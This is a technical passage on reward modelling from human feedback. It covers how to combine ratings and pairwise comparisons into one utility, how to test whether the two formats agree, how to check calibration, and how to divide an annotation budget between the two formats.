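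Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons replaces $\lambda$ with a less visible setting, the length of the second stage. If the second stage is short, the model stays close to what it learned from the ratings, much as it would under a prior centered on the parameters from the first stage. A long second stage can overwrite most of what the model learned from the ratings, including their scale, so its final scores may no longer predict ratings.

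The developers of ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, trained it on ratings and comparisons in separate stages. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they first trained it to predict several absolute ratings. They then used comparisons to train only a scaling variable and a small layer that weights those ratings. The scaling variable acts as the gain, converting weighted rating points into the unit of the Bradley–Terry curve.

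### Strength of preference from other signals

A developer without ratings can still learn about the size of a gap from other signals, as ResponseRank does. Kaufmann and colleagues fit gaps to a ranking of comparisons by strength, with an anchor of gap zero added at the bottom. The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of that ranking if items are picked one at a time, with chances proportional to $e^{\text{gap}}$.

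For example, if the stronger of two preferences has a gap of 2 and the weaker a gap of 1, the observed ranking has probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e+1}\times\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.49$$

If the gaps are swapped, the probability is only 0.22. Training therefore widens the gap for stronger preferences without anyone having to state the strength of a preference in units of utility.

The test with real people used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. The researchers tried three signs of strength and measured the results on RewardBench 2:

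- Agreement among the four annotators raised the score by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry. It also matched Bradley–Terry's full result with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$).
- Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices, which took extra time.

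Response times worked well in the simulations but poorly in this experiment, which is a useful correction. The gain from agreement is harder to interpret because the Bradley–Terry baseline ignored how the four votes split. A likelihood that counted every vote would also use that information, so the experiment doesn't show that ranking is better than counting votes.

### Checks on the finished model

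Pairwise accuracy can't show whether a model has combined the two kinds of data properly, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one response wins 73% of its comparisons with another. A model that predicts a score gap of 1 assigns the correct probability to a win, and its average loss is 0.58 per vote. A model that predicts a gap of 10 has the same accuracy, but it assigns a win a probability of 99.995%, and its average loss is 2.7.

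A developer should therefore check calibration separately for each format, on prompts with no ratings or comparisons in the training data. For comparisons, the developer can fit a logistic curve in $k(s_i - s_j)$ to the held-out votes. If the scores are well calibrated, $k$ is close to 1. A value of 0.5 means the predicted gaps are twice as large as they should be. For ratings, the developer can plot the held-out ratings against the scores. The slope should match the gain used in training, and the mean squared error should be close to $\sigma^2$ once everything is in units of utility. A combined loss could hide a problem, because a good fit to one format can offset a bad fit to the other.

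Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps in simulations where the true utilities are known. This shows whether a model distinguishes large gaps from small ones, but multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the correlation, so it can't replace the calibration checks.

A developer can test sensitivity to $\lambda$ by retraining the model with the assumed rating noise halved and doubled. Starting from $\sigma = 0.8$, halving the noise gives a $\lambda$ of about 3.1 and doubling it gives 0.20, compared with the original 0.78. Each value needs several random seeds, since otherwise ordinary variation between training runs could look like an effect of $\lambda$. The developer can then compare the held-out losses for each format and count how often the highest-scoring response to a prompt changes. If these choices hardly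 change, an approximate noise level is good enough, but if many of them do, the developer needs a better estimate before trusting the model.

The $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions on held-out comparisons should also be roughly $1/(2\sigma^2)$. If it is far smaller, the ratings are less useful for predicting comparisons than their noise level implies. The rating errors may be correlated, perhaps because a few annotators gave most of the ratings, or people may judge different things when they rate and when they compare.

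## Testing whether ratings and comparisons share one utility

A joint fit always produces a single preference vector, even if people judge different things when they rate and when they compare. To state the assumption exactly, let $w_C$ be the vector that unlimited comparisons would give and $w_R$ the vector that unlimited ratings would give. The two formats share one utility if

$$w_R = \kappa\, w_C \quad \text{for some } \kappa > 0$$

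The relative scale $\kappa$ accounts for the gain of the rating scale and any difference in noise. Ratings can also have their own link function and offsets for annotators and prompts. None of this changes the ratios between weights. Suppose the comparison weights $w_C$ are $(1, -0.1)$ for correct facts and length in tens of words. A correct fact then makes up for 100 extra words in comparisons, and under a shared utility the same must hold in ratings. If a correct fact makes up for only 30 extra words in ratings, no scale or offset can reconcile the two formats.

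When each response has its own utility, the shared-utility assumption requires ratings and comparisons to imply the same order of responses, with the gaps between their utilities in the same proportions.

### Seeing one answer or two

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered about $24 for the intact dictionary or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. Shifting or stretching the price scale can't reverse an order, so the two groups weighted the dictionaries' features differently. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but anyone can judge a torn cover on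 its own.

Chatbot answers have some features that are easy to judge in isolation and others that are hard to judge without a comparison. Someone who reads a single answer about a drug's side effects may not notice that it leaves out the most serious one, but the omission is obvious next to an answer that includes it.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found another reversal in 1971. They offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a poor chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the prizes, which are also in dollars.

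Both experiments used prices, and ratings may agree more closely with choices. *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2000) cites a study of several survey methods in which ratings and choices were compatible with one utility after a correction for scale, but statements of willingness to pay were not. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between ratings and comparisons, which also favours a shared utility, at least for the images they studied.

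### Comparisons without a utility

Comparisons can even conflict with each other. Amos Tversky showed this in 1969 with a series of bets in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Some people ignored the small difference in chances between neighbouring bets and took the larger prize, but took the better chance when choosing between the first bet and the last. These choices form a cycle, which no list of utilities can reproduce. Tversky had picked participants who showed this tendency in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that such people exist but not that they are common.

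Noise also produces cycles. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. A count of cycles therefore means little until we know how many to expect from noise.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports human data that illustrate the problem. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 sampled questions. Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs. One person judged each pair in one order, and a different person judged it in the other. The two verdicts differed for 14.5% of pairs in the easier set, where the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% in the harder set, where one model wrote all six. In the harder set, an average of 6.5 of the 30 judgements per question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. But the two people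 disagreed on an average of 5.0 pairs per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change for that reason alone. That leaves at most 1.5 changes for cycles and everything else, and almost none in the easier set.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves when a single score per response can represent a set of comparison probabilities. Each response $i$ must have a positive number $h_i$ such that the odds of $i$ beating $j$ are $h_i/h_j$. This condition is stricter than requiring the preferences to have no cycles. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

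They also prove that when no such numbers exist, a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the closest set of Bradley–Terry probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to show. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with odds of 2 to 1. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fit gives the responses equal utilities. If nobody compares A with C, the fit predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, although C would actually win 67% of the time. Developers can't detect this problem in most reward-model datasets, because each response appears in only one comparison.

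#### Annotators who each have a utility

A group can lack a common utility even if every member has one. If one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Pooling annotators can also make ratings and comparisons disagree about a single pair. Suppose 70% of annotators put poem C 1.5 units above poem D, and the other 30% put it 5 units below. Average ratings on an unlimited scale favour D, because $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 5 = -0.45$. But each annotator has only one vote, however strong the preference, so C wins about 57% of the votes under the logistic curve. The two formats conflict because one utility is fitted to a group that has two, even though each annotator used the same utility in both formats.

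### How often people contradict their ratings

The best-known experiment on AI responses is by Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the pairs and chose an answer or called the two equal. Four workers judged every item. The researchers combined three workers' judgements for each item, turned the ratings into a preference for the higher-rated answer, and compared the results:

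| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, which the paper calls an inconsistency problem. They favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. In another 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other favoured one answer.

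Bansal and colleagues don't report how much disagreement noise alone would produce, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. One worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half a match. Scoring the table above the same way gives $40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1\%$. So ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with other people's.

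This slightly favors the shared utility, because both sides of the table combine judgments from three people and should be less noisy than one person's. Suppose we ignore ties and treat all pairs as equally hard. If each worker picks the better answer 71% of the time, one worker matches the majority of three others 63% of the time, and two such majorities match 68% of the time. The change of format would then lower agreement by about five percentage points, far from 59.4%, and by less if ratings are noisier than comparisons.

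Pairs of answers that got opposite verdicts in the two formats also had closer ratings than pairs on which the formats agreed, as we would expect if the disagreements came from noise. The researchers suspect that when answers are close, people fall back on one favourite quality, such as accuracy. One of their examples involves a dense answer and a dull one, but the abstract and the main text give opposite accounts of which format favoured density, and a single example would not show which format generally does.

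They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the comparison model by 4.3. The paper concludes that each evaluation format favours the model trained on it. But with 553 test prompts, the 0.7-point difference under ratings is well within sampling error, so only the comparison model's advantage when people compared answers is solid.

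### Newer evidence from model judges

Most of the newer studies test language models as judges. Feng and colleagues had thirteen models both score and compare answers to 650 questions. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its comparisons for 77.7% of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality, but for only 41.5% when one model had written them all. It also changed its verdict for 43.6% of these harder pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so inconsistency within its comparisons could explain most of their disagreement with its scores. It could explain less of the disagreement for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which changed its verdict after a swap for only 25.0% of the harder pairs but gave conflicting scores and comparisons for 67.5%.

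Coarse scores are a likely reason that ratings and comparisons conflict. Model judges tend to bunch their scores near the top, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that some gave even rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asked judges for scores on a finer scale, averaged over the probabilities the judge gave to each score, and used similar probabilities to resolve unclear comparisons. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Reading the judge's answers differently can't remove a real difference in preferences, so at least a third of the original conflicts came from the measurement.

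*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest sign that ratings and comparisons weight style and substance differently. The researchers took pairs of answers for which they knew a judge's preference, then rewrote the losing answer to be wordier or to sound more confident or flattering, without improving its substance. Across four open models, the rewrite reversed about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of preferences based on scores. If both formats reflected the same utility with little noise, the rewrite should reverse about the same share in each. These judges seem to give style more weight relative to substance when they compare answers than when they score them.

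Tripathi and colleagues recommend scores as the more robust format, but an insensitive score may miss real differences as well as superficial ones. When two answers followed formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. Identical scores were correct in that test, but they don't show that the judges would give different scores if one answer were slightly better.

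The raw rate of disagreement between ratings and comparisons is a poor test of a shared utility because most disagreements come from pairs with nearly equal utility. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for recovering the correct ranking. A likelihood accounts for this because it gives each item in a close pair a probability near one half of being preferred.

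### The pooling test

Researchers in marketing and transport have long combined different kinds of preference data. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, describe the approach of giving each kind its own amount of unexplained variation, and Hensher and colleagues (1999), in *Combining sources of preference data*, review tests of whether one process produced the different kinds. The standard test, which Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere set out in 1993, takes four steps here:

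1. Fit the comparisons alone and record the log-likelihood $L_C$.
2. Fit the ratings alone, with their own link and offsets, and record $L_R$.
3. Fit both together, with weights $w$ for comparisons and $\kappa w$ for ratings, and record $L_J$.
4. Calculate $2(L_C + L_R - L_J)$ and compare it with a chi-squared distribution on $d-1$ degrees of freedom.

Here $d$ is the number of features whose weights both kinds of data identify. The separate fits have $2d$ weights in total. The joint fit has $d$ weights and one relative scale, so it has $d-1$ fewer free parameters. If the two formats share a utility, the extra parameters only fit noise, and the chi-squared distribution describes how much they tend to improve the fit.

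Suppose there are six features, the separate fits have a total log-likelihood of −1204.0, and the joint fit has −1212.5. The statistic is $2 \times 8.5 = 17.0$. With five degrees of freedom, noise alone would push the statistic above 11.07 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects a single vector.

Leaving out $\kappa$ would make the test reject too often, because a difference in noise would count as a difference in preferences. With a single feature, the test can't distinguish two weights of the same sign, because $\kappa$ can always rescale one to match the other.

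The test also assumes that everything else in the model is right, which makes some false alarms easy to avoid:

- **Prompt effects.** If long answers mostly go with hard questions, and raters score answers to hard questions lower, ratings make length look bad while comparisons within prompts don't. The prompt offsets described for the joint fit remove this difference.
- **Different responses or people.** If experts compare and volunteers rate, a rejection may only mean that experts and volunteers want different things. Data from a pilot like the one described earlier avoid this, because the same annotators judge the same responses in both formats.
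- **Dependent answers.** When each annotator gives many answers, the statistic is often larger than chi-squared allows. A parametric bootstrap from the joint model, with differences between annotators included, shows how large the statistic gets when the utility really is shared.

### A rejection that did little harm

Conlon and colleagues ran such a test on 909 Dutch consumers. Participants rated eight imaginary yoghurts, one at a time, by stating the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would buy each one. They then made eight choices, each time picking one of two yoghurts or neither. The yoghurts differed in seven features, such as price and fat content. The researchers used an ordered-category model for the ratings and a logistic model for the choices, and let the weights vary from person to person.

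The joint model had a log-likelihood of −20,607.4, and the model with separate weights had −20,530.6. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 153.6, above the 5% critical value of 25.0 on 15 degrees of freedom, so the test rejects shared weights. A curved rating scale can't explain the rejection, because the cut-points were free. More than half of the improvement in fit came from letting the spread of preferences between people differ by format. The average weights differed too. Recyclable packaging was worth 40% as much as a cut in fat from 3.5% to 0.5% when people chose, and 70% as much when they rated.

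The researchers found some support for the prominence effect, in which the most important feature gets extra weight in choices. They also suggest that in the ratings, people exaggerated their dislike of high prices in the hope of cheaper yoghurt. Neither explanation fits all the differences. But people who cared more about a feature in one task also cared more about it in the other, and a model that treated the two tasks as unrelated fitted far worse than the joint model.

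About half the participants made further choices that the models had not seen. The table gives the average error in the predicted share of people choosing each option:

| Yoghurts on offer | Choices only | One shared utility | Separate but related utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

The model that the test had clearly rejected predicted the shares for whole groups as well as the other models did, or slightly better. Errors about individuals can cancel out in group shares. Yoghurts described by seven facts are also much simpler than chatbot answers.

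### How large is the difference?

A large enough sample will reject any shared model, since no two formats agree perfectly. Suppose the example with six features has 2,000 yes-or-no answers. Separate vectors improve the log-likelihood by 8.5, or about 0.004 per answer, so the probability given to the actual answer rises by about 0.4% on average. With ten times as much data and the same preferences, the test statistic would be around 125, but the practical difference would be no larger. A small pilot, by contrast, can easily miss a difference that matters.

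A plot of the overlap set helps diagnose a mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Each point is a compared pair, with the utility gap from the ratings-only fit on the horizontal axis and the gap from the comparisons-only fit on the vertical axis. Under a shared utility, the points scatter around a straight line through the origin. If highly rated pairs have larger gaps in comparisons than the line predicts, the ratings are probably saturating. If points fall above or below the line depending on the pair's difference in length, people weigh length differently in the two formats. Each point needs error bars in both directions, because the two estimated gaps for a close pair will often have opposite signs by chance.

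To check whether the difference between the two utilities matters, the analyst can hold out some prompts and predict their comparisons with both the comparisons-only model and the shared model. If the shared model predicts better, the ratings are useful for predicting comparisons even if the test rejects a shared utility. If the project also needs an absolute level, the analyst should repeat the check on held-out ratings, because a shared model can improve predictions for one format and worsen them for the other.

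### What to do about misfit

**A curved rating link** is the easiest remedy. It replaces a straight line with learned cut-points or another rising curve. Estimating the ends of the curve takes a fair number of very good and very bad responses. Because a rising curve preserves order, it can't fix a case like the dictionaries.

**A small deviation for ratings** lets the formats differ without separating them completely:

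$$w_R = \kappa\,(w_C + \delta), \qquad \delta_k \sim N(0, s^2)$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives the shared model, and a very large $s$ gives separate ones. Suppose comparisons put a feature's weight at 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20. Ratings, converted to the same scale, put it at 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10. The estimated weight for comparisons is then:

| Model | Weight | Stated standard error |
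|---|---|---|
| Shared, $s = 0$ | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Deviation with $s = 0.3$ | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Separate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With $s = 0.3$, even unlimited ratings would give no more information about this weight than a set of comparisons with a standard error of 0.3. This remedy requires someone to estimate $s$, which is difficult with few features, and to decide which of the two vectors the reward model should follow. Using separate outputs in a neural network avoids choosing $s$, but someone still has to make the same decision.

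**Annotator-level vectors** are for groups that have no common utility. Each annotator gets a vector drawn from a distribution around the group average, as in the yoghurt model. This requires many answers from each person, preferably in both formats, and much more computing. It also doesn't determine how to combine the annotators' utilities. In the two-poem example, averaging the utilities favours D and a majority vote favours C, and statistical methods can't determine which is fairer.

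Using **one rubric for both formats** addresses the problem before data collection. When Feng and colleagues had model judges write criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, verdicts that changed with the order of the answers became 16.1% less common. Human annotators could use the same rubric for ratings and comparisons, but the benefit may not carry over. A rubric also limits the utility to the criteria its author included.

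**Choosing the format closest to the intended use** means giving up the joint fit and anything the other format could have added. Ratings suit chatbots, whose users usually see one answer, while comparisons suit a system that picks the best of several candidates. But the closest format isn't always the one that best reflects what people need. Someone who buys the tidy dictionary because it was the only one shown may later need the 10,000 entries it lacks. A comparison would have revealed that useful difference, but in the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues, comparisons increased the weight given to empty confidence. Developers need to find out which features change weight between formats before they decide which format to trust.

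### When to keep the shared model

A shared vector can be slightly wrong and still give better estimates than separate ones, because it draws on more data. Take one weight, with the relative scale known. Let $v_C$ and $v_R$ be the variances of its estimates from comparisons and ratings, and $\delta$ the true difference between the formats. The shared estimate has a variance of $v_Cv_R/(v_C+v_R)$ and a bias of $\delta\,v_C/(v_C+v_R)$. Adding the squared bias to the variance and comparing the total with $v_C$ shows that sharing improves the estimate of the comparison weight exactly when

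$$\delta^2 < v_C + v_R$$

Sharing helps if the true difference between the weights is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference. A test can fail to reject a shared weight even when sharing would increase the error. In the example with weights of 0.50 and 0.90, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01} = 0.22$. The estimated difference of 0.40 is only 1.8 standard errors, so a test at the 5% level would not reject a shared weight. But if the true difference is 0.40, the shared estimate has a typical error of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for comparisons alone.

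The tolerance also shrinks as data accumulate, because both variances fall while the true difference stays the same. Ratings that measure something slightly different may improve the estimates when a developer has a few hundred comparisons but could make them worse when there are 100,000, so the held-out check is worth repeating as the dataset grows.

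## Dividing a labelling budget between ratings and comparisons

A project that fits one utility to both ratings and comparisons still has to decide which judgements to pay for. The choice depends on how much each answer narrows down the utilities the project needs and on how much the answer costs. We can calculate the first from the likelihoods before collecting any labels.

### What one answer reveals about a gap

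Take two responses A and B with a utility gap $d = u_A - u_B$. A rating has normal errors with noise level $\sigma$. In a comparison, A wins with probability $\Phi(d/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the noise in the perceived gap. (In Thurstone's Case V, $\tau$ is $\sqrt2$ times the noise in each impression.)

If annotators rate each response once, the difference between the two ratings has variance $2\sigma^2$. The two ratings therefore provide $1/(2\sigma^2)$ of information about $d$, or $1/(4\sigma^2)$ per rating.

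For a comparison, let $p$ be the probability that A wins and let $y$ be 1 if A does win and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $d$ is $p'(y-p)/(p(1-p))$. Fisher information is the average square of this derivative, and the average of $(y-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$, so

$$I(d) = \frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{\phi(d/\tau)^2}{\Phi(d/\tau)\,\Phi(-d/\tau)}$$

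where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. When the responses are equally good, $\phi(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi)$ and $p(1-p) = 1/4$, which gives $2/(\pi\tau^2)$, or about $0.64/\tau^2$. The information falls as the gap grows:

| Gap | Better response wins | Information from one comparison | It beats two ratings if $\tau$ is below | It beats one rating if $\tau$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.64/\tau^2$ | $1.13\sigma$ | $1.60\sigma$ |
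| $\tau$ | 84% | $0.44/\tau^2$ | $0.94\sigma$ | $1.32\sigma$ |
| $2\tau$ | 98% | $0.13/\tau^2$ | $0.51\sigma$ | $0.72\sigma$ |

If annotators formed the same two impressions in both formats and, when comparing, reported only which one was higher, we would see $\tau = 1.41\sigma$. For a close pair, the comparison then carries $0.32/\sigma^2$ of information, one rating carries $0.25/\sigma^2$ and two ratings carry $0.50/\sigma^2$. The comparison is more informative per judgement, but it requires reading two responses. It is less informative per response read, because reporting only the sign of the difference loses 36% of the information in the two ratings.

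A thumbs-up rating loses just as much information. Two thumbs-up ratings of responses near the neutral level together carry $0.32/\sigma^2$, so at $\tau = 1.41\sigma$ a comparison carries as much information per response read and twice as much per judgement. Thumbs-up ratings also saturate, so rating a response $2\sigma$ above the neutral level gives only a fifth as much information as rating one at that level.

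### Adding the costs

If a rating costs $c_R$ and a comparison costs $c_C$, in seconds or in money, a comparison of a close pair is the better buy when

$$\frac{c_C}{c_R} < 2.55\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

For the distorted photographs in TID2013, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured a noise ratio of 1.24, which makes the right-hand side about 2. A comparison took less than half as long as a rating. Comparisons of close pairs therefore gave about 4.4 times as much information per second as ratings, and even at a gap of $2\tau$ the two formats gave nearly the same amount.

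Text is different because reading takes most of the time. If an annotator needs 60 seconds to read a response and 5 seconds to answer, a rating takes 65 seconds and a comparison takes 125. A comparison is then worthwhile only if its noise is below $1.15\sigma$. These times are invented, and a project should time its own annotators because prompts and interfaces vary widely.

An annotator who has read both responses could rate and compare them in 135 seconds, against 130 for the two ratings alone. Fageot and colleagues point out that most of the effort of judging a long text or video goes into reading or watching it, so extra questions add little. It is less clear how much information the comparison adds. It adds none if the annotator simply picks the response she has just scored higher, but it can still separate responses with equal scores, as it did for nearly half of the tied pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference.

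### More than two responses

With two responses, half of the information in the ratings concerns their average utility, which doesn't affect which one is better. With $d$ responses the wasted share is only $1/d$. Comparisons waste nothing in this way, so their advantage per judgement is largest for isolated pairs. If all $d$ responses are close in quality and annotators compare every pair equally often, comparisons give the more accurate gaps when

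$$\tau^2 < 1.27\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{d-1}$$

The limit on $\tau$ is $1.60\sigma$ for two responses, $1.30\sigma$ for four and close to $1.13\sigma$ for a hundred.

Shah and colleagues, who ran the Mechanical Turk experiments, proved a result that doesn't need the responses to be close. It concerns the minimax risk, which is the mean squared error of the best possible estimator in the worst case. Let $n$ be the number of judgements, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs, and let no utility be further than $B$ from zero. For a large enough $n$, the risk per item with ratings is exactly

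$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}$$

and the risk with comparisons lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\tau^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\tau^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi(2B/\tau)\,\Phi(-2B/\tau)$$

Both formats have the factor $d/n$, so with enough data the choice between them depends only on the noise levels and $B$.

The constants are too far apart to show which format is better in practice. The largest possible value of $\kappa$ is 1/4, when all utilities are equal. Even then the bounds are 0.0002 and 80, so the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only when $\tau$ is below $0.11\sigma$, and that ratings are better only when $\tau$ is above $71\sigma$. With $B = \tau$, the range where it guarantees neither widens to between $0.01\sigma$ and $237\sigma$. Shah and colleagues advise estimating the two noise levels from a few samples and then using their bounds to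 choose a format, but every ratio anyone is likely to measure falls inside this range.

The true constant is probably modest. In simulations with $B = \tau = 1$, Shah and colleagues later found that the total squared error was at most about nine times $d^2/n$, whereas the upper bound allows a factor of about 10,000. For small budgets, they recommend an expander, a sparse but well-connected comparison graph in which each response is compared with only a few others. This gives an error of the same order as comparing all pairs.

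### When a mixture beats either format

If annotators see randomly chosen responses and pairs, each extra minute of ratings adds about the same amount of information about every gap, and so does each extra minute of comparisons. The format that adds more per minute should then get the whole budget, because information from the two formats adds up and a mixture will give an amount between what each would give alone. Mixing helps only if the better format differs between pairs or between stages of the project.

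The SCoRa simulations fit this pattern. In the earlier test with equal costs and randomly chosen judgements, at every budget, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mixture gave almost the same correlation between estimated and true utilities, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

Fageot and colleagues then looked for a setting in which a mixture wins, and changed several things at once:

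- The utilities came from a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails produce a few items far above the rest.
- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- Errors on the best items counted most, because each item had a weight of $e^u$ in the correlation.
- The ratings came first. A preliminary fit to them then steered the comparisons towards pairs with high estimated utilities.

With these changes, a mixture was always best. The gain was largest with yes-or-no answers, a cost ratio of 8 to 1, a budget of 100,000 and items from five known clusters. The weighted correlation was around 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. The exact split hardly mattered, provided each format got at least a tenth of the budget.

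Three features of the setup weaken that result somewhat. A budget of 100,000 would allow 1,000 ratings of every item, whereas annotators of chatbot answers typically judge each response only a handful of times. The weights are also so extreme that the measure depends very little on most of the items: among 100 Cauchy draws without clusters, the highest is usually more than ten units above the second, which gives it over 20,000 times the weight. Finally, the researchers chose the cost ratios themselves and didn't time real judges.

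Some of the improvement must also come from choosing pairs well, whatever the format of the first stage. When comparisons got the whole budget, there were no ratings to guide the choice of pairs, and fewer than 1% of random pairs contain two of the top ten items. The appendix has a fairer test, in which a first round of comparisons could guide the choice of pairs in the second. With five-level ratings and costs of 3 to 1, starting with ratings still gave the best result, with the budget split roughly evenly. This test is better evidence for combining formats, though all the answers were again simulated.

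### Choosing each judgement in turn

Goldberger and Rudi choose each judgement after seeing the answers so far, rather than fixing the split between ratings and comparisons in advance. Their goal is to find the $k$ best items in a pool. They measure failure by the expected opportunity cost, meaning the total utility of the true top $k$ minus the total utility of the $k$ items selected, so choosing an item that just misses the top $k$ counts far less than choosing a bad one.

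One strategy, called the knowledge gradient, is to ask for the judgement that would most improve the selection if the project stopped right afterwards. With yes-or-no answers, this often fails to identify a useful judgement, because one vote can move the estimates only a little and may not be enough to change the selected set. Every judgement then appears to have no value, even though several together could change the set.

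Goldberger and Rudi instead look for doubt near the cut-off. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Approximate the current knowledge of the utilities by a normal distribution with means $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Find a threshold $q$ such that the expected number of items above it is $k$.
3. Add up the expected mistakes. A selected item contributes the average amount by which it might fall below $q$, and any other item the average amount by which it might exceed $q$.
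4. For each possible rating and comparison, calculate how far the answer should shrink $\Sigma$, and how far that would reduce the sum.
5. Divide each reduction by the cost of the judgement, ask for the judgement with the highest result, update the estimates and start again.

For example, suppose $q$ is 2 and a selected item has an estimated utility of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its expected shortfall is 0.20. A judgement that reduced the standard deviation to 0.8 would lower the shortfall to 0.13, so it is worth 0.07. An item with the same standard deviation but an estimate of 5 has an expected shortfall of 0.0004, so more judgements of it would be nearly useless.

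Step 4 contains the information formula from the start of this section. For a judgement with design row $z$, the linear predictor has a current variance of $v = z^\top\Sigma z$. The expected share of that variance that the answer removes is

$$\delta = \frac{\beta^2 v}{1+\beta^2 v}\cdot\frac{\phi(\alpha)^2}{\Phi(\alpha)\,\Phi(-\alpha)}$$

where $\beta$ is the precision parameter of the format and $\Phi(\alpha)$ is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up or a win. The last factor is 0.64 when the answer is a coin toss and falls when it is predictable.

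These formulas help explain why ratings come first. In the main simulations, the utilities have a prior variance of 10, ratings are correct 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. At the start, a rating should remove about 3.2 units of variance, summed over all the items, and a comparison about 5.1. If a comparison costs three times as much as a rating, ratings remove nearly twice as much variance for the same money. Later, the contenders are close to one another and well above the neutral level, so the result of a comparison is harder to predict than a rating, which will probably be a thumbs-up.

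#### The average utility is a trap

The first version of the method favoured ratings because it counted information about the average utility, which doesn't help to rank the items. For example, two items might have independent prior variances of 10 and be compared so often that the gap between their utilities is known. Each utility still has a variance of 5, because the average of the two is unknown. A rating would reduce that variance without helping to choose between the items.

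Goldberger and Rudi fix this by letting the threshold move with the utilities. If every utility is one unit higher than expected, the threshold also rises by one unit, so their method gives no credit for learning the average. This step is unsuitable for a project that needs a release threshold, because the labels must also measure the overall level of the utilities.

#### What the simulations found

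The simulated pools held 10 to 160 items, and the budget allowed four ratings per item. In one example, the aim was to find the best two of 40 items, and each comparison used as much of the budget as three ratings. The method spent the first half of the budget mostly on ratings, spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the better items. In the second half, it moved gradually to comparisons of items near the cut-off. For the last part of the budget, 5% in this example, it switched to the knowledge gradient, because gathering information for later choices is no longer worthwhile when few choices are left.

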